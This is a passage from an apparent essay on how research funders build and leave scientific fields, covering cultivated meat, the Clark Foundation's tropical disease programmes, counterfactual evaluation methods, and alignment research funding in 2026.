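2. New Harvest stores the data securely, then sorts it with the help of partners.
3. Researchers, nonprofits and other companies can use the results freely.

Daan Luining, a co-founder of Meatable, signed the first agreement in July 2026. New Harvest has paid for its share of the work from general donations so far and is looking for money to keep the data online.

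One agreement is only a start, and the scheme has limits. A company's creditors may prefer to sell its data, and records can be hard to understand once the people who made them have left. The BioBricks catalogue showed that a large collection is worth little if nobody has checked and documented it. A funder that helps to start a company could ask the founders at the beginning to agree to release its data if it closes. They would probably be more willing to agree then than later, when they have investors to satisfy.

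### Has cultivated meat failed?

In November 2026, The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* summarised a *Financial Times* article that blamed the decline on high costs, slow regulators, sceptical consumers and the difficulty of moving from laboratory to factory. The Good Food Institute's own polling partly supports the claim that consumers are sceptical. In June 2025, 19 percent of Americans said they were likely to buy cultivated meat, and another 25 percent said they were somewhat likely to.

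Friedrich had responded in September to earlier claims that the field was dead. He concedes that states have banned the product, that money for factories is very scarce and that approvals have taken years, but argues that none of this counts against the science. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost €250,000. Mosa Meat, a Dutch company, now says it has cut its costs by a factor of 100,000, which Friedrich calculates is about €8 a pound. He also cites an adviser who reviewed confidential cost studies from five companies and believes that, with large factories, these companies could match the price of ordinary meat.

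These claims are encouraging, but most of the figures come from companies that need investors. Some cover only ingredients, and the adviser's conclusion depends on factories that the companies haven't built. GFI's industry report is more cautious than GFI's president, Friedrich. It found no new peer-reviewed study of production costs in 2025, and said two optimistic company-commissioned studies left out too much detail for outsiders to check. Friedrich also says that if cultivated meat never matches the price of ordinary meat, the reason will be poor execution, not impossible science. That claim would be hard to disprove, because a critic can't easily distinguish bad management from a process that is too expensive.

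Friedrich is more persuasive when he says that the science has improved. But cheaper growth media don't make a profitable business, and only three companies sold their products steadily throughout 2025. Upside Foods began selling chicken in California restaurants in November 2026, according to Protein Report's *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants* (2026). A restaurant launch shows that the product exists, but not that it is profitable, because a company can sell a few expensive meals at a loss. On present evidence the industry is in serious trouble, but its critics have not shown that the trouble is permanent.

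### The academic field in 2026

The university field is in better shape than the industry. In October 2015 Mark Post, who made the first burger, held what Friedrich calls the world's first conference on the science of cultivated meat. There were hardly any specialists to invite, so Post asked scientists from medicine or conventional meat research to speculate about how their work might apply, and they gave 19 of the 21 scientific talks. By the end of 2025, GFI's map of the field listed more than 230 researchers and 28 university courses. GFI promotes the field, and some of the researchers it counts may do little work on the subject, but their number is already within the range that sociologists give for a specialty.

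The early markers of a field are fairly secure in cultivated food. Researchers in Japan founded their own society for it in 2025, so the meetings no longer depend on a few Western nonprofits.

Independent grants are the most convincing marker. Awards have come from South Korean ministries, several European research councils, NASA and the USDA, so no single sympathetic official could be behind them all. The field can probably survive the loss of any one funder, which was not true in 2015. It is more exposed in the United States, because federal funding is falling there just as investors have left and the USDA's main grant has ended.

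Cultivated meat does not yet clearly have a dedicated review panel. Tufts and UC Davis both won their largest federal grants from general programmes, where they competed with proposals on unrelated subjects. Singapore runs a grant programme for future foods, and India invited its first proposals on "smart proteins" in 2025. Both calls also cover other proteins, but they are a step towards a dedicated panel if the agencies repeat them.

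There is little evidence on permanent posts. The Tufts University Center for Cellular Agriculture has reported that Tufts planned to hire five new professors in the field, but it isn't clear how many the university has appointed. Elsewhere, many of the researchers on GFI's map probably hold posts in tissue engineering or food science and could return to those subjects if the money for cellular agriculture ran out. That would be a loss, though a smaller one than in a field where everyone depends on grants for a salary.

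Former students have only begun to run laboratories. Stout, who earned his doctorate with Kaplan at Tufts, is now an assistant professor there and can train his own students. This is encouraging, but it would be more so if departments with no previous interest in cultivated meat hired people like him. They have had little time to do so, since the first American doctoral students in the field started only about ten years ago.

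## Planning the funder's exit

The nonprofits that first backed cultivated meat are still working on it, so nobody knows how the field would fare without them. The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, by contrast, spent most of its $90 million for tropical diseases on schistosomiasis, river blindness and trachoma, and ended each programme in a different way.

When a funder leaves, researchers lose its money, but they may also have relied on the funder for scarce materials, meetings and decisions about what to study next. Someone else has to provide each of these, or researchers have to manage without it.

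The fullest account is *The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation's Tropical Disease Research Program* (Asbury, Cline and Gammino, 2000), a review for the Foundation based on its records and 37 interviews. Joseph Cook, who ran the programme for 20 years, commented on the draft. The review is generous to him but frank about what went wrong.

| Disease | Years | Spending | Grants | What Clark left behind |
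|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schistosomiasis | 1974–1994 | $32.4 million | 332 | A vaccine task force with little money |
| River blindness | 1985–1998 | $21.6 million | 144 | Shared research materials and a network of laboratories |
| Trachoma | 1984–1999 | $28.1 million | 151 | A new organisation to distribute a donated drug |

The review's summary reports 691 grants for schistosomiasis alone. This must be a mistake, because the review's appendix lists 332, and Weisz and Tousignant give 691 as the total for the whole programme.

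### A vaccine that was always five years away

In 1973 the world spent about $3 million on schistosomiasis research. Clark entered the field the following year with $2 million. Donald Hoffman, a biophysicist and former management consultant, had considered 13 areas of work in poor countries, including disaster relief and crafts, looking for one where a fairly small sum would make a large difference.

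Hoffman drew up a research plan with target dates, and one trustee compared the approach to NASA's. Some scientists thought it absurd to schedule discoveries. NASA had mostly needed to combine existing technologies, whereas nobody knew whether a vaccine could make people immune to this parasite. The main NIH institute for infectious diseases had decided not to work on a vaccine yet because too little was known about how the parasite affects the immune system. Cook later recalled immunologists telling him every five years that a vaccine was about five years away.

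About half the money went to immunology and vaccines. Meanwhile, drug companies solved much of the problem themselves. By about 1980 doctors were widely using two effective drugs, praziquantel and oxamniquine, and the Clark Foundation soon stopped looking for new ones. Praziquantel was too expensive for many poor countries, so the Foundation paid chemists to find a cheaper way to make it. They didn't find one, but a Korean company did, and by 2000 a tablet cost about 10 cents.

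Praziquantel, a cheap pill, weakened the case for a vaccine. Clark continued anyway, partly because scientists expected the parasite to become resistant to the drug. By 2000, no significant resistance had developed.

The programme produced a lot of science. Clark's grantees were 3 percent of the schistosomiasis researchers in a large medical database, but they wrote 32 percent of the papers published between 1970 and 1984. But the count begins four years before Clark's first grant, so it partly reflects the Foundation's choice of people who were already productive.

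### Thirteen years of leaving

The board decided to leave schistosomiasis in September 1981, and the programme ended in 1994. Clark withdrew in stages:

1. By 1983 it had ended nearly all its grants for drug development.
2. In 1983, 1985 and 1987 it held competitions for vaccine research that used molecular biology. The first funded six of 18 invited applicants.
3. In 1987 it paid Vanderbilt University to run a task force that would coordinate vaccine research. It told researchers that future money would go to the task force and not to individual laboratories.
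4. In 1991 it moved the task force to the WHO, and supported it there until 1993.

This was much gentler than the end of Warren's programme at the Rockefeller Foundation, and some researchers were grateful for the time to adjust. But no new funder appeared during that time. Clark had assumed that the WHO would lead vaccine research from then on, and by late 1992 its staff were already disappointed with the results. The NIH and the European Union kept paying for some research, although the European money did not support American laboratories. No company would develop the most promising candidates.

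Several researchers told the reviewers they had lost a leader as well as a source of money. One had assumed the programme would go on forever.

A task force can coordinate research that others fund, but it can't replace their money. Before relying on the WHO, Clark could have asked how much of its own money the WHO would commit to the vaccine, and for how long. A vague answer would have been a useful warning while Clark still had years of grants left to give.

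Spending figures contained an earlier warning sign. Worldwide spending on schistosomiasis research had risen from $3 million a year to $7 million by 1979, but Clark's own grants probably made up about $2 million of the increase, and American prices had risen by more than 60 percent. Other funders may have been giving hardly any more in real terms. A funder that plans to leave should subtract its own grants and adjust for inflation before deciding that a field no longer needs its money.

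### Larvae for everyone

Clark's river blindness programme aimed only to develop a vaccine. Black flies spread the disease by carrying a parasitic worm from person to person. Few university laboratories studied the worm, because its life cycle takes about a year, researchers had no cheap test animal, and the worms were hard to obtain outside the affected countries.

In its first plan, the Foundation assumed that researchers could get the materials they needed. Scientists at a planning workshop corrected this, and Clark eventually spent $4.6 million, about a fifth of the programme's budget, on shared supplies. Scientists at Johns Hopkins and Cornell produced infective larvae and sent them to other laboratories. Clark also paid for collections of the parasite's DNA and for a bank of blood serum from people in affected areas, some of whom were naturally immune. Researchers could get no larvae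 in 1984, but by 1994 they could get 100,000 a year.

This time Clark set up the task force three years into the programme, and it coordinated about ten institutions for more than a decade. Members got used to sharing materials and results while they still had grants.

In 1987 the drug company Merck offered ivermectin, a safe and effective treatment for river blindness, free to anyone who needed it. Clark's advisers debated whether a vaccine still made sense and concluded that it did, since the drug had to be taken every year for many years. Asbury and colleagues think that Clark, by making this choice, may have missed a chance to fund studies of whether the free drug was stopping the spread of the disease, a question few people were studying.

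The Foundation commissioned a formal evaluation in 1994, which reported that the number of laboratories working on the disease had grown from six to 30 in ten years. Neither evaluator was impartial. Hoffman, who provided that figure, was the programme's first director, and Eric Ottesen had been a grantee, an adviser and the head of the task force. The count also doesn't show how many of the 30 laboratories depended on Clark. But Clark probably deserves much of the credit, because a new laboratory could do very little without larvae.

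Hoffman and Ottesen thought a vaccine was still a long way off, but that the researchers could now compete for public money. Clark then looked for one international organisation to take over the programme. It apparently found none, and in 1998 made its last grants to individual laboratories.

The search for a successor had failed again, but the researchers were in a stronger position than their colleagues in schistosomiasis. By 2000 the NIH was supporting several of the leading scientists, and the European Union had started a three-year programme worth $1.5 million a year, close to Clark's average of $1.7 million. But the EU programme paid for partnerships between European laboratories and developing countries, so American laboratories could not simply use it to replace their Clark grants.

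The network also contributed to a discovery that Clark had not planned or directly funded. Researchers found that the worms depend on bacteria living inside them, which gave doctors a new way to attack the parasite. One scientist told the reviewers that informal conversations within the network had helped. In 2000 a former Clark grantee reported the first successful treatment of patients by targeting the bacteria.

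### Giving up on a vaccine

Trachoma is a bacterial eye infection that children catch repeatedly in places with little clean water. Over many years it scars the eyelids until the lashes turn inward and scrape the eye, which can cause blindness. In 1984 neither the NIH nor the WHO made any grants for research on it.

Clark again paid for vaccine research, but from the beginning it also paid for practical studies, which produced results sooner. The studies gave health workers a simple scale for grading the disease, showed that washing children's faces helped prevent it, and showed that nurses could perform the eyelid surgery. From 1990 Clark cut back the vaccine work and spent more on controlling the disease. It expected the NIH to take over some of the vaccine research, because the same species of bacteria causes a common sexually transmitted infection that the NIH was already studying.

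Early trials suggested that a single dose of azithromycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, could replace weeks of treatment with an unpleasant ointment. In 1992 Clark brought Pfizer and two NIH institutes together to plan a larger trial. Pfizer and the NIH supported it, and Clark helped research teams in three African countries follow the same procedures.

Pfizer later decided to donate the drug. In 1998 the company and the Foundation announced the International Trachoma Initiative, a separate nonprofit run by Cook. It began in five countries and combined the antibiotic with surgery, face-washing and better sanitation. Clark's staff had learned something about negotiating with drug companies from an otherwise failed $4.3 million programme on schoolchildren's health.

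In 2000, Asbury and colleagues worried that Pfizer might lose interest in donating once its patents expired, which would happen in 2005 for the American patent. Pfizer kept donating, and *The history of the neglected tropical disease movement* reports that the donation had grown to more than 120 million doses a year by 2015.

Of Clark's exits, this one helped patients most, but it is a poor model for most funders of research. The Initiative delivers treatment, so its success isn't evidence that trachoma research became a lasting field. It also depended on a company that already had the right drug and was willing to give it away. A funder who wants laboratories to survive has more to learn from the river blindness programme, even though that programme never produced a vaccine either.

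### What Clark could have checked

Asbury and colleagues trace many of the problems to assumptions that the Clark Foundation never tested properly. Its staff expected resistance to praziquantel, quick results from molecular biology, and companies that would turn promising candidates into vaccines. The last assumption was especially important because no foundation of Clark's size could afford to develop a vaccine alone. Clark knew the obstacles, having paid for surveys of what kept drug companies out of tropical diseases, but it doesn't seem to have asked whether any company would take on this vaccine.

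Asking such questions takes little effort. A funder can list the assumptions its plan depends on and set a date to review each one. For example, Clark might have decided in 1981 to reconsider the schistosomiasis vaccine if praziquantel was still working in 1986.

The Foundation also needed people who could tell it to stop. The 1994 evaluation was the only formal one in 25 years. Clark's advisory committee included grantees because so few other people knew the subject. John Coleman, the Foundation's president in the early 1980s, complained that his advisers sometimes avoided hard questions. When staff missed a scientific target, they tended to change their methods but keep the goal. Bringing scientists into tropical disease research was one of the programme's explicit aims, but nobody counted how many it had brought in.

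Two or three scientists from neighbouring fields who did not stand to receive grants could have reviewed each programme every few years for a tiny fraction of its cost. They might have been too cautious about vaccines, as outsiders often are about new subjects. But even a sceptical review would have made the Foundation explain why it was continuing to fund the programme.

Clark's exits improved mainly because it planned them earlier. It created the schistosomiasis task force six years after deciding to leave, but the river blindness network was already working well when its funding began to fall. For trachoma, Clark and Pfizer agreed on a successor organisation before Clark left. Sidney Weinberg, a trustee, had argued in 1989 that a foundation that only hopes others will take over leaves the result to chance.

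Most small funders will leave only one field, so they can't learn by practice as Clark did. Within the first few years, they should discuss who might fund the field next, and they should tell grantees roughly how long the money will last. They also need enough money in reserve to withdraw gradually. New Harvest's five months of money was too little for a doctoral student to finish a thesis, let alone for a field to find a new funder.

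### From survival to a global campaign

Clark was one of several modest funders in this field. Hotez argues that Rockefeller, MacArthur, the Burroughs Wellcome Fund and the NIH kept American research on neglected diseases going until 1999, when the Gates Foundation arrived and funding rose dramatically. He leaves Clark out, perhaps because it did not focus on hookworm, which he studies.

"Alive" is probably the right word, since money was still scarce in the 1990s and the number of scientists had not grown significantly, according to the 2021 history, which Hotez co-wrote. River blindness and insect-borne disease gained laboratories in those years, but these two areas were small parts of a much larger subject. The early funders can still claim some credit for what followed, since Hotez says the Gates Foundation's money built on research they had supported.

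Advocates also revived Warren's old label, "great neglected diseases." Molyneux (2012), in *The 'Neglected Tropical Diseases'*, writes that it had fallen out of use until the WHO and a German aid agency began holding meetings in Berlin in 2003. Two papers in 2005 and 2006 then grouped 13 conditions as the neglected tropical diseases. According to the papers, the same poor people often had several of these diseases at once, and health workers could treat seven together for less than a dollar a person, using mostly donated drugs.

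Politicians found this much easier to support than a list of unfamiliar parasites. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started a programme in 2006 with $100 million over five years. Britain promised £50 million in 2008 and another £195 million in 2012. In January 2012 drug companies, governments and the Gates Foundation met in London and promised to expand their efforts. Molyneux put the value of donated drugs at $2 billion to $3 billion a year.

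The campaign has helped many patients. WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026) reports that 63 countries had eliminated at least one of the diseases by June 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2020.

The "neglected" label did much less for the laboratory research it first described, because most of the new money and all of the donated drugs went to treatment. According to DNDi, a nonprofit that develops drugs for neglected tropical diseases, research funding for them fell by $34 million, or 9.1 percent, between 2009 and 2018. Over the same period, total funding for neglected disease research, which also includes HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, reached a record $4 billion. These figures imply that the neglected tropical diseases received about $340 million in 2018, less than a tenth of the total.

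Public agencies eventually carried the work further. *R&D for Neglected Tropical Diseases*, a fact sheet from the advocacy coalition GHTC, lists several schistosomiasis vaccines in development as of 2024, including one in mid-stage human trials with support from the NIH and the Defense Department. But 30 years after Clark left, there was still no vaccine in use.

### A few large payers

The broader total has fallen since its 2018 peak. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) found a 10 percent drop in 2022, mostly because inflation had reduced what the money could buy. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the 2023 total at $4.17 billion, nearly $650 million below the peak. That comparison evidently adjusts for inflation, because the total originally reported for 2018 was $4 billion.

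A few organisations provide most of this money. The Gates Foundation gave 83 percent of philanthropic funding in 2023, according to Impact Global Health. The US government was the largest funder overall, providing $1.4 billion in 2010, about 45 percent of the world total, according to CPHI Online's *US Government Is 'Largest Funder of Global Health R&D'*. Some years ago, Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* described the risk that American politics might turn against such spending.

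In *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities*, Davis (2026) describes researchers at a tropical medicine conference in November 2026 as "reeling from two years of deep funding cuts and layoffs". Christopher Braden of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told them that the CDC had lost half of its malaria control funding when USAID closed. The CDC then broke up its division of parasitic diseases and malaria. It moved some of the laboratory work and treatment programmes elsewhere and kept a core malaria group, but lost many experienced staff.

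These losses affected disease control more directly than university research, and USAID had mostly paid to deliver existing treatments. The 2023 total predates the losses, so it doesn't include any research money lost since. Drug developers are worried, though. DNDi's head of fundraising says "the party is over" in Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*.

*Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some funders would let the weaker nonprofits fail as aid shrinks. That might save money if the survivors took over the best projects. But a nonprofit can lose its funding because its main donor changed priorities, as happened to Clark's grantees, and its research may be no worse than that of a group whose donor stayed.

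## Measuring what the funder changed

Some of a subject's growth after a foundation starts funding it would have happened anyway. The foundation tends to get the credit for the growth, but it can claim only the part it caused. Evaluators use the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened without the funder. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators need a substitute, such as a similar subject that received no money or the applicants whom the funder turned down.

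### Twenty grants left to explain

MacArthur's vector network has one of the better claims to have changed a field. Over its ten years, NIH grants in vector biology rose by about 70, from about 50 to more than 120, but the budget of the main NIH institute involved doubled. If vector grants had only kept pace with the budget, there would have been about 100 by 2000:

- Expected from budget growth: 50 × 2 = 100
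- Left to explain: 120 − 100 = 20

This figure is sensitive to small errors in the starting number, which is approximate. If the NIH had 45 vector grants in 1990, budget growth would account for 90 later grants and leave 30 unexplained. If it had 55, only 10 would be unexplained. The figure also depends on the assumption that doubling the budget doubles the number of grants. If the average grant had grown by 25 percent, budget growth would account for only 80 grants and leave 40 unexplained.

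The network may not have caused all of the remaining 20. Beaty and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the mosquito genome project, which would probably have gone ahead without MacArthur. The WHO was also funding work in the field. But a bigger NIH budget doesn't automatically help a subject with few good applicants, so the network may also have contributed to some of the other 50 new grants. Twenty is a reasonable central guess, but the true number could be well above or below it.

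The other measures in the evaluation are weaker. Beaty and colleagues count the new journal *Insect Molecular Biology* twice, first by including its papers in their total and again by listing the journal as a separate sign of the field's revival. Counting only the five general journals they searched, such as *Science* and *Nature*, would be fairer. Presentations on vectors at the main American tropical medicine meeting rose from fewer than 50 a year to more than 200, but members of the network organised some of the sessions.

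Most of the people who wrote the evaluation came from the network. An outsider might have chosen different measures, and would probably have looked for a comparison subject at the same NIH institute. Parasite biology would not have been suitable, because MacArthur was funding it too. If a similar subject without a private funder had grown from 50 grants to 90, the network could claim credit for about 30 grants, but very little credit if that subject had grown to 120.

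### New Harvest's $17 million

Many funders measure their success by follow-on funding, the money their grantees later win elsewhere. In 2022 New Harvest estimated that its $3.2 million in research grants had drawn "well over $17 million" from other nonprofits and government agencies. That is about $5.30 for each dollar granted. New Harvest had also spent about $3 million on staff and other programme costs, which brings its total spending to $6.2 million and lowers the ratio to about $2.70 for each dollar spent.

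The lower ratio is a better guide for donors, who had to pay for the staff as well as the students. It may be slightly unfair to New Harvest, because some of the $3 million probably paid for work that was not meant to attract grants.

Both ratios depend heavily on one award, the $10 million federal grant to Tufts, which New Harvest cites as proof that its approach works. If the $17 million includes that grant, as seems likely, the rest comes to about $7 million, or $1.10 for each dollar New Harvest spent.

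A charity's estimate of the funding that followed its own also depends on which later grants it counts. According to The ALS Association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending*, the NIH has given $415.9 million to researchers the association funded after its Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 fundraising campaign. The report classes only $208.6 million of this as follow-on funding, though a less careful charity could have claimed all of it.

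Even a careful ratio can't show what the grantees would have raised without New Harvest. David Kaplan, for example, was already a well-known tissue engineer before his first New Harvest student arrived. If equally good applicants whom New Harvest rejected had still raised $4 for every dollar they asked for, its grants would have added only about $1.30 per dollar, not $5.30. New Harvest would also need to compare cellular agriculture with similar fields, because investors and governments were becoming interested in new foods at the same time.

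### Comparing winners with losers

One small Canadian charity, the Manitoba Medical Service Foundation, has made the comparison with rejected applicants. It gives new health researchers up to C$35,000 for one year. *An output evaluation of a health research foundation's enhanced grant review process* (Hammond, Lê and colleagues, 2017) followed 118 people who applied between 2008 and 2012, 88 of whom received a total of C$1.9 million from the foundation. By mid-2014, those 88 had won C$19 million as lead investigators from Canada's three federal research agencies, a return of about nine to one after subtracting the original cost. Including federal grants on which they were only collaborators raises the return to 34 to one.

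These returns look less impressive when compared with the results of the rejected applicants. Of the 88 grantees, 34 (39 percent) led a federal grant within the period, compared with 4 of the 30 rejected applicants (13 percent). At the rejected applicants' rate, about 12 of the grantees would have led one, so the foundation's money could explain at most about 22 of the 34.

Even 22 is probably too many. The foundation's panels scored each project out of 20. Among grantees whose projects scored 14 or more, 32 of 76 later led a federal grant. Only 2 of the 12 with lower scores did, hardly a better rate than among people who received nothing. This suggests that the foundation was mostly good at picking people who would have done well anyway, though 12 people are too few to be sure.

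Hammond and colleagues were trying to show that the foundation picks well. But the better a funder picks, the less of its grantees' later success it can credit to its money. The fairest test of the money's effect would compare the 12 funded projects that scored between 9 and 13 with the 16 unfunded projects in the same range, which were about as good.

The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* summarises the institute's similar but much larger comparison, across six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who won an early-career grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15 percent of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. So most of the advantage came from existing differences between winners and other applicants,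 and the small remaining gap could be due to chance.

The study also found that early winners did better later mainly because they were more likely to apply again. Reviewers did not seem to favour them. A funder could therefore get some of the benefit of a grant very cheaply by encouraging good applicants to reapply after a rejection.

Any effect may also fade. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. It found that the near misses received an average of $290,000 less from the NIH over the next five years, but the difference disappeared in the following five. A funder who counts follow-on grants after five years may therefore be measuring a temporary advantage.

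These results come from established fields, where a rejected applicant can usually try another funder. In a new field there may be no other funder, so a seed grant could make a larger difference. It would be worth repeating these studies in new fields to find out whether it does.

### Does private money attract public money?

A private grant can attract public money by producing early results, but it could also displace public money if an agency decides that the subject already has a private funder. Small grants in newborn medicine offer some evidence that private grants attract public money. *Success and opportunities of the American Academy of Pediatrics Marshall Klaus research* reports that people who won these grants were more successful than rejected applicants at getting one kind of NIH career award. However, the winners did not publish significantly more, and they may have been stronger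 candidates to begin with, as in Manitoba.

Comparing whole subjects is closer to what a field-builder needs. Researchers at NYU Stern studied private lobbying and NIH funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, and found that lobbying affected NIH research grants. This is good evidence that private money can influence public funding, but the private money paid for lobbying rather than experiments, and a new subject in chemistry has no patients to lobby for it.

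Federal funding can also attract private funding. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* estimates that each extra federal dollar brings American universities 33 cents from other sources. Private and state funders may treat a successful federal application as a sign of quality. When private and federal funding rise together, an evaluator can't assume that the private money came first.

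It can be hard to separate one funder's contribution from another's, even when the records are good. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) used the acknowledgements in scientific papers to trace who paid for research on CRISPR, a method of editing genes, at two groups of American institutions. Government agencies supported every stage of the research, while philanthropists concentrated on developing the technology. The philanthropists' money came on top of public funding, but we can't tell from the acknowledgements how much each source contributed to a result.

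None of these studies found that private grants displaced public money, but none looked for this in a small new field, where one foundation may pay for nearly everything. The case that private grants attract public money is stronger than the case that they displace it, though nobody has reliably measured how much seed funders attract.

### A test based on collaboration

Grant counts are only one way to tell whether a field has formed. The physicist Luís Bettencourt and the historian David Kaiser looked at who writes papers with whom. They treated each author in a subject as a point, and drew a link between any two authors who had ever published together on it. They found that the number of links, E, grows with the number of authors, N, according to a simple formula:

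E = A·N^α

A and α are constants that differ from field to field. If α is 1, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of authors, so the average author has as many co-authors in a large field as in a small one. If α is greater than 1, the average rises as the field grows. Once the average passes a certain level, scattered groups of co-authors join into one connected group that contains most of the authors.

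In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) put A at 0.38 and α at 1.22 for quantum computing. The table compares this with an imaginary field that has the same number of links at 100 authors but an α of 0.99. Each author has 2E/N co-authors on average, because each link connects two people.

| Authors | Links if α = 1.22 | Average co-authors | Links if α = 0.99 | Average co-authors |
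|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 2.1 | 105 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 244 | 2.4 | 208 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,737 | 3.5 | 1,023 | 2.0 |

The value 0.99 comes from cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in simple equipment at around room temperature. In *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a report on eight fields, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) counted 1,637 authors and 871 publications on cold fusion. These authors never joined into one large group, whereas those in quantum computing did when there were only about 171 of them. Quantum computing had also not become denser before 1994, when Shor's algorithm gave researchers a shared problem. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur followed the report with a journal article, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009).

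The contrast is striking, but cold fusion was the only failed field among the eight. Bettencourt and Kaiser thought the change was probably necessary for a successful field but not enough to identify one, since large collections of unrelated papers can show it too. Later work casts doubt on whether it is necessary. *Scale-free identity* (2024) found no large connected group in economic sociology, social network analysis or web science, although α was above 1 in all three. Yet economic sociology has had professors and textbooks for decades. Of the 50 research topics studied in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018), only 22 went through the full change, and nine showed little or no sign of a large group.

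A funder also can't set a target number of authors, because in the 2015 paper the large group formed at 18 authors in research on H5N1 bird flu and at 6,285 in sustainability science. A funder that requires its laboratories to write papers together will raise the number of links even if no one else cares about the subject. The funder could remove every paper it paid for and see whether the large group stays connected. That would show whether the field now depends on the funder, but not who created it.

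### The fields nobody writes about

Unlike cold fusion, most failed subjects leave few papers and are never studied by a historian. This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted. Imagine that 40 new subjects all held yearly workshops and eight became fields. Someone who studied only those eight would find workshops in every one and might recommend them, unaware that workshops had not been enough for the other 32.

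Snodin and Kinniment studied eight fields that succeeded and two that failed. If they had studied only the successful ones, risk-tolerant funding would have seemed to explain the success, but both failed fields had it too.

The same bias affects studies of people. The NIH near-miss study found that scientists who narrowly missed a grant went on to write papers with more impact than the narrow winners did. This is more likely because the weaker applicants gave up after a rejection, leaving only the stronger ones to compare, than because failure made scientists stronger. RoRI found little robust evidence across its six funders that failure had this effect.

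To avoid selection bias, a historian should choose subjects by how they began, regardless of how they turned out. A foundation's old annual reports list the subjects it started funding in, say, 1985. Following all of them to the present would be tedious, but it would give a success rate, which the famous cases can't provide.

### Planning the comparison in advance

It is much easier to set up a comparison before making the first grant than to reconstruct one 20 years later. A small funder could do it in five steps:

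1. Write down what would count as success, such as public grants, permanent posts, and people still working on the subject after ten years. Count each of these for the five years before the programme starts.
2. Choose three or four similar subjects that the funder doesn't plan to support, and count the same things there.
3. Have reviewers sort the applications into three groups: clearly good, clearly weak, and too close to call. Fund the good ones, and draw lots among the close ones.
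4. Follow everyone who applied, including those who were turned down, for at least ten years.
5. Pay somebody outside the programme to do the counting, and publish the results whatever they are.

Suppose 40 people apply and there is money for 15. The funder might support nine outright and draw lots among 12 similarly rated applications for the other six places. The six who lose the draw are a fair comparison for the six who win, because chance decided which of them got funded.

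Some funders already do part of this. In *Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of BWF Interdisciplinary Postdoctoral to Faculty Transition*, Sekhon, Scott and colleagues compared winners of a Burroughs Wellcome Fund award with groups that included rejected finalists. The award helps physical scientists and engineers move into biology, so it resembles many field-building grants. The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute compared 115 winners of an NIH award for unconventional research with 120 applicants who had scored well but received nothing. Rejected finalists are a weaker comparison group than people who lost a lottery, but a funder only needs to keep their names.

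The main difficulty is the small sample. After five years, the funder in the example would have 30 people who won the draw and 30 who lost. If grants doubled the chance of winning public money from 20 to 40 percent, about 12 winners and six losers would get it, but luck alone could fairly easily produce a gap that size. Several small funders could get a clearer answer by using the same rules and pooling their results.

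A draw also measures only a grant's effect on the person who gets it. Rejected applicants may still attend the funder's course, use its materials or find a job in a laboratory it helped to start. If the programme helps everyone in the subject, winners and losers will look alike, and the programme will seem useless. So the funder also needs the comparison subjects. Three or four are too few for a precise estimate, but they would have shown MacArthur whether 120 grants was unusual.

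## Alignment research outside frontier labs in 2026

Donors to alignment research seem never to have set up a comparison of this kind, and the field has grown too fast for anyone to reconstruct one easily. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Much of it takes place in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Private donors have funded most of the work outside the labs for about a decade. The field now has more money than any of the fields above had at the same age, but it has few of the university posts that made those fields last.

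### The early donors

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, gave about $7 million to 37 research projects, mostly with money from Elon Musk. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The center's founder, Stuart Russell, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so alignment research had a prominent supporter early on.

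Two funds supported smaller projects. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Until 2024 it gave $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, many of them to individuals with no employer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

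The training programme MATS, which began in late 2021, pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months and pays the newcomers' living and computing costs. It resembles New Harvest's fellowship, except that MATS fellows join a mentor's project instead of spending years in a university laboratory.

### A billion dollars from one funder

Coefficient Giving is no longer a small funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

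The table combines these figures with estimates for other large funders from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million |
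| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

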